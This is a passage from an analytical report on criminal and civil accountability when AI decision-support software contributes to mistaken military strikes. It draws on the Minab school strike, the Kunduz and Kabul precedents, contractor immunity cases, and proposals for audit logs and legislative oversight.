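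National military law offers a simpler route. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Minab revisited* (2026), a blog commentary, cites Article 92 of the US Uniform Code of Military Justice. A conviction under that article requires proof that a person had a legal duty and culpably neglected it, but not that they intended to hit civilians. A court-martial could convict the colonel of ignoring the complaint. However, the colonel's own armed forces decide whether to bring the charge.

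### Advisers, officials and suppliers

The adviser, the official and the supplier's engineers did not order the strike, so a prosecutor would have to show that they helped someone else commit a crime. Under the case law of the Yugoslavia tribunal, the help must have had a substantial effect on the crime, and the helper must have known it would assist the crime. The help can come long before the crime and from far away. The Rome Statute is stricter and generally requires a helper to act "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime. It has a separate rule for people who knowingly contribute to a group's criminal plan, which could cover an engineer who maintains software for a unit he knows is using it to target civilians. These rules do not cover the supplier in the depot case, whose staff only made a bad change to a screen.

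American courts have made it difficult for victims' families to sue the company instead. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court protected contractors from claims over a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew about. The depot's supplier would argue that its release notes disclosed the missing dates. NSPM-11's ban on unapproved changes could strengthen this defence, because a supplier could say that the government had approved the faulty version.

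In an older case close to decision support, relatives of people killed on Flight 655 sued the makers of the Vincennes' combat system. In 1992 a federal appeals court dismissed the suit, reasoning that the immunity for combat activities also barred claims against the manufacturers. If other courts follow that ruling, even a company that hid a known fault might escape a suit over a wartime strike.

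Human Rights Watch argues that companies have a responsibility under the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights to avoid contributing to abuses, and should investigate more carefully when they sell to parties in a conflict. Victims can't sue on the basis of those principles alone. A government buying from these companies has more leverage, since it can require them by contract to report faults and refuse to pay those that don't.

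### The argument that AI creates a responsibility gap

Jain (2021), in *Autonomous cyber capabilities and individual criminal responsibility for war crimes*, describes a "responsibility gap" that can arise when a person relies on an algorithm. Applied to targeting recommendations, the argument runs:

1. Nobody is guilty of a war crime without the required state of mind.
2. An officer who relies in good faith on a mistaken recommendation lacks that state of mind.
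3. The people who built, tested and approved the software did not foresee the particular attack, so they lack it too.
4. Software cannot be guilty of a crime.
5. Therefore an attack can kill civilians through an avoidable mistake without anybody being criminally responsible.

The first and fourth premises are sound under current law. The second holds for the second analyst but not obviously for the colonel, whose good faith is doubtful after the complaint. The third is often true because knowledge is spread among many people. The supplier knew about the update, the official knew why old images were dangerous, and the analyst knew the score, but none knew all three. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) quotes officials who attribute the Minab strike to an accumulation of smaller decisions. Opinio Juris' *The Iranian School Strike* (2026)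 calls this diffusion of responsibility itself a risk factor, since each person may assume somebody else has checked.

Accepting recklessness as enough for criminal liability would narrow the responsibility gap but not close it. *Autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute*, the Asser Institute's summary of an article on the subject, concludes that even this lower standard would probably not be met in most cases where humans and machines work together.

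The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller replies that soldiers without AI also kill civilians by accident, and that the law treats those deaths as accidents too. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) reports his view that the accountability gap matters only if it is larger than the one that exists when states use only human soldiers. That comparison is fair to ask for, but difficult to make when people and software produce a decision together. One reason to expect a larger gap with AI is that an officer who trusts a mistaken score has an honest excuse that an officer with no evidence would lack.

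Commanders have a duty to decide lawfully whatever tools they use. Blanchard and Bruun note that humans are responsible for legal decisions and can't transfer that responsibility to a machine, so a commander can't treat the software as the decision-maker. But this duty doesn't establish the guilty state of mind that a criminal conviction requires.

Holding commanders responsible can also be unfair. Suppose a major takes over the cell the day before the strike, unaware of the complaint, with orders to clear 30 targets an hour. The major has neither the dates nor the time to look for them. Punishing the major for the depot would also be ineffective, because the next officer would work from the same screen. Villar's objection to approval without context applies here, since the major's signature adds no real check.

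It seems best to hold people responsible for the parts of the process they control. The major controls whether to ask for a new image, the colonel controls the cell's procedures, and a general may have set the pace of 30 an hour. Human Rights Watch argues that a military can't excuse poor precautions by citing time pressure it created. The same reasoning supports disciplining whoever set an impossible pace, even when nobody is guilty of a war crime.

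Vuletić (2025), in *Accountability in Autonomous Combat*, goes further by proposing a new crime of negligently deploying an autonomous weapon, which would reach designers and officials as well as soldiers. A similar offence for decision support could cover the colonel's failure to restore the dates. It would need a clear list of duties so that engineers and officers could tell which mistakes were criminal. Strict liability is easier to defend when it requires the state to compensate victims than when it sends a careful officer to prison.

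### Kunduz and Kabul

Two US strikes in which AI had no known role show how rarely such mistakes led to punishment before. On 3 October 2015, an American gunship attacked a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The crew was looking for a building held by the Taliban. According to US Central Command's investigation, published in April 2016, the aircraft had taken off early without a full briefing, and its data link had failed. The coordinates led to an open field, and the crew picked out the hospital instead because it resembled a description of the target. Headquarters had the hospital on its no-strike list but didn't notice that the crew was about to fire on it.

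The investigators found that some personnel had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict. Sixteen service members, including a general, received administrative or disciplinary measures, such as reprimands and removal from command, but none faced criminal charges. The head of Central Command said that the attack wasn't a war crime because nobody had intended to hit a hospital. Under the broader standard, investigators would also have had to ask whether anyone had knowingly accepted the risk.

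On 29 August 2021, a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Operators had followed an aid worker's car for about eight hours, believing he was preparing an attack. The military defended the strike until a New York Times investigation cast doubt on its account. The Air Force's inspector general then found mistakes, poor communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for existing beliefs. Video showed a child at the scene two minutes before the launch, but he thought an operator could easily have missed the child. He found no violation of law, and in December 2021 the defense secretary accepted recommendations that did not include any punishment.

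These cases support Heller's point that AI did not create the gap. But in both, investigators could reconstruct what people had seen and said, which allowed the military to discipline individuals for Kunduz. If software had recommended the hospital as a target, investigators would also have needed to know how it produced that recommendation and what it displayed. Both inquiries were internal, and the independent international investigation of Kunduz that Médecins Sans Frontières asked for never took place.

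### The record an investigator needs

Boothby (2026), in *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack*, wants an inquiry to examine all available information about such a strike, whatever its classification, including the munition, mission records, video and who was in the building. If software contributed to the target's selection, the file should also contain the following:

| Record | What it would establish about the depot |
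|---|---|
| Model and software version | The cell was using the summer update |
| Input data and its age | The newest photograph was three years old |
| Score and threshold | How far 0.88 was above the cut-off |
| What the reviewer saw | No date appeared on the screen |
| Time spent | The analyst took two minutes and opened no other record |
| Changes | Whether somebody turned "possible rocket store" into "rocket store" |
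| Reasons for approval or rejection | Why the colonel did not ask for a new photograph |

Investigators who have the software version and its inputs can rerun it and test whether a newer photograph would have changed the score. For a language model, they also need the original answer, because the same question can produce a different answer when asked again. Records of rejected targets can help show what the colonel knew. A colonel who had rejected two other depots because their photographs were old would find it hard to claim ignorance of the problem.

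A detailed log would be easy to store. At an assumed 50 megabytes per target, 1,000 targets a day for 38 days would take about 1.9 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. Security is a stronger objection, since the log would be valuable to an enemy. The military could encrypt it and limit access, as it does with other targeting files.

No published US rule appears to require all seven items for each strike. The Pentagon's 2020 principles for ethical AI call for "traceable" systems with auditable methods and data sources, but don't specify what a strike file must contain. Its main manual on operational testing of AI calls for evidence about a system's performance, not a log of every decision made with it. Blanchard and Bruun describe audit trails as a commonly agreed measure in talks on autonomous weapons and recommend using them for decision support too. Secret orders may already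 require more, but Central Command could not say whether AI contributed to a 2024 strike, which suggests that any such records are hard to use.

Some civilian rules are more specific. When the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems take effect, software that identifies people remotely by their faces will have to log each use, the database searched, the image that produced a match and the people who verified it. Users will generally have to keep the logs for at least six months. The Act exempts military systems, so a European police force may have to keep better records of a face match than an army keeps of a target.

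Detailed logs can also make people defensive. An analyst who knows that investigators will check how long a file was open may leave it open without reading it, or avoid writing down a doubt. Aviation authorities deal with this by separating safety investigations, which look for causes, from proceedings about blame. Findings also need to reach other units quickly, as the US military's handling of Minab shows. *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (Cohen, 2026) reports that Central Command allowed only a handful of officers to see what investigators had learned from interviews, although it could have helped commanders who were still carrying out strikes. A short factual warning without names would have protected the inquiry and still let other units know which records to check.

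### Payments to victims and oversight by legislators

Victims are more likely to receive a voluntary payment than a court award. After Kunduz, the US military paid about $6,000 for each person killed and $3,000 for each person injured, without accepting legal liability. After the Kabul strike, it offered the family payments and help with relocation. Such payments can arrive sooner than a judgment, but the military decides who qualifies and how much they get. By contrast, the European Convention on Human Rights gives people wrongfully detained in Europe an enforceable right to compensation.

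Legislators can make it harder to keep the facts secret, though they can't convict anyone. In March 2026 more than 40 US senators asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth whether his forces had used AI tools to choose targets and whether they had drawn up a no-strike list before the war. According to Mabourakh, the senators received no substantive answer. In July, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported a further demand for the findings. Such requests depend on the Pentagon's cooperation. From January 2027 the Democrats' new majorities will control the committees and be able to issue subpoenas, although the administration could fight these in court.
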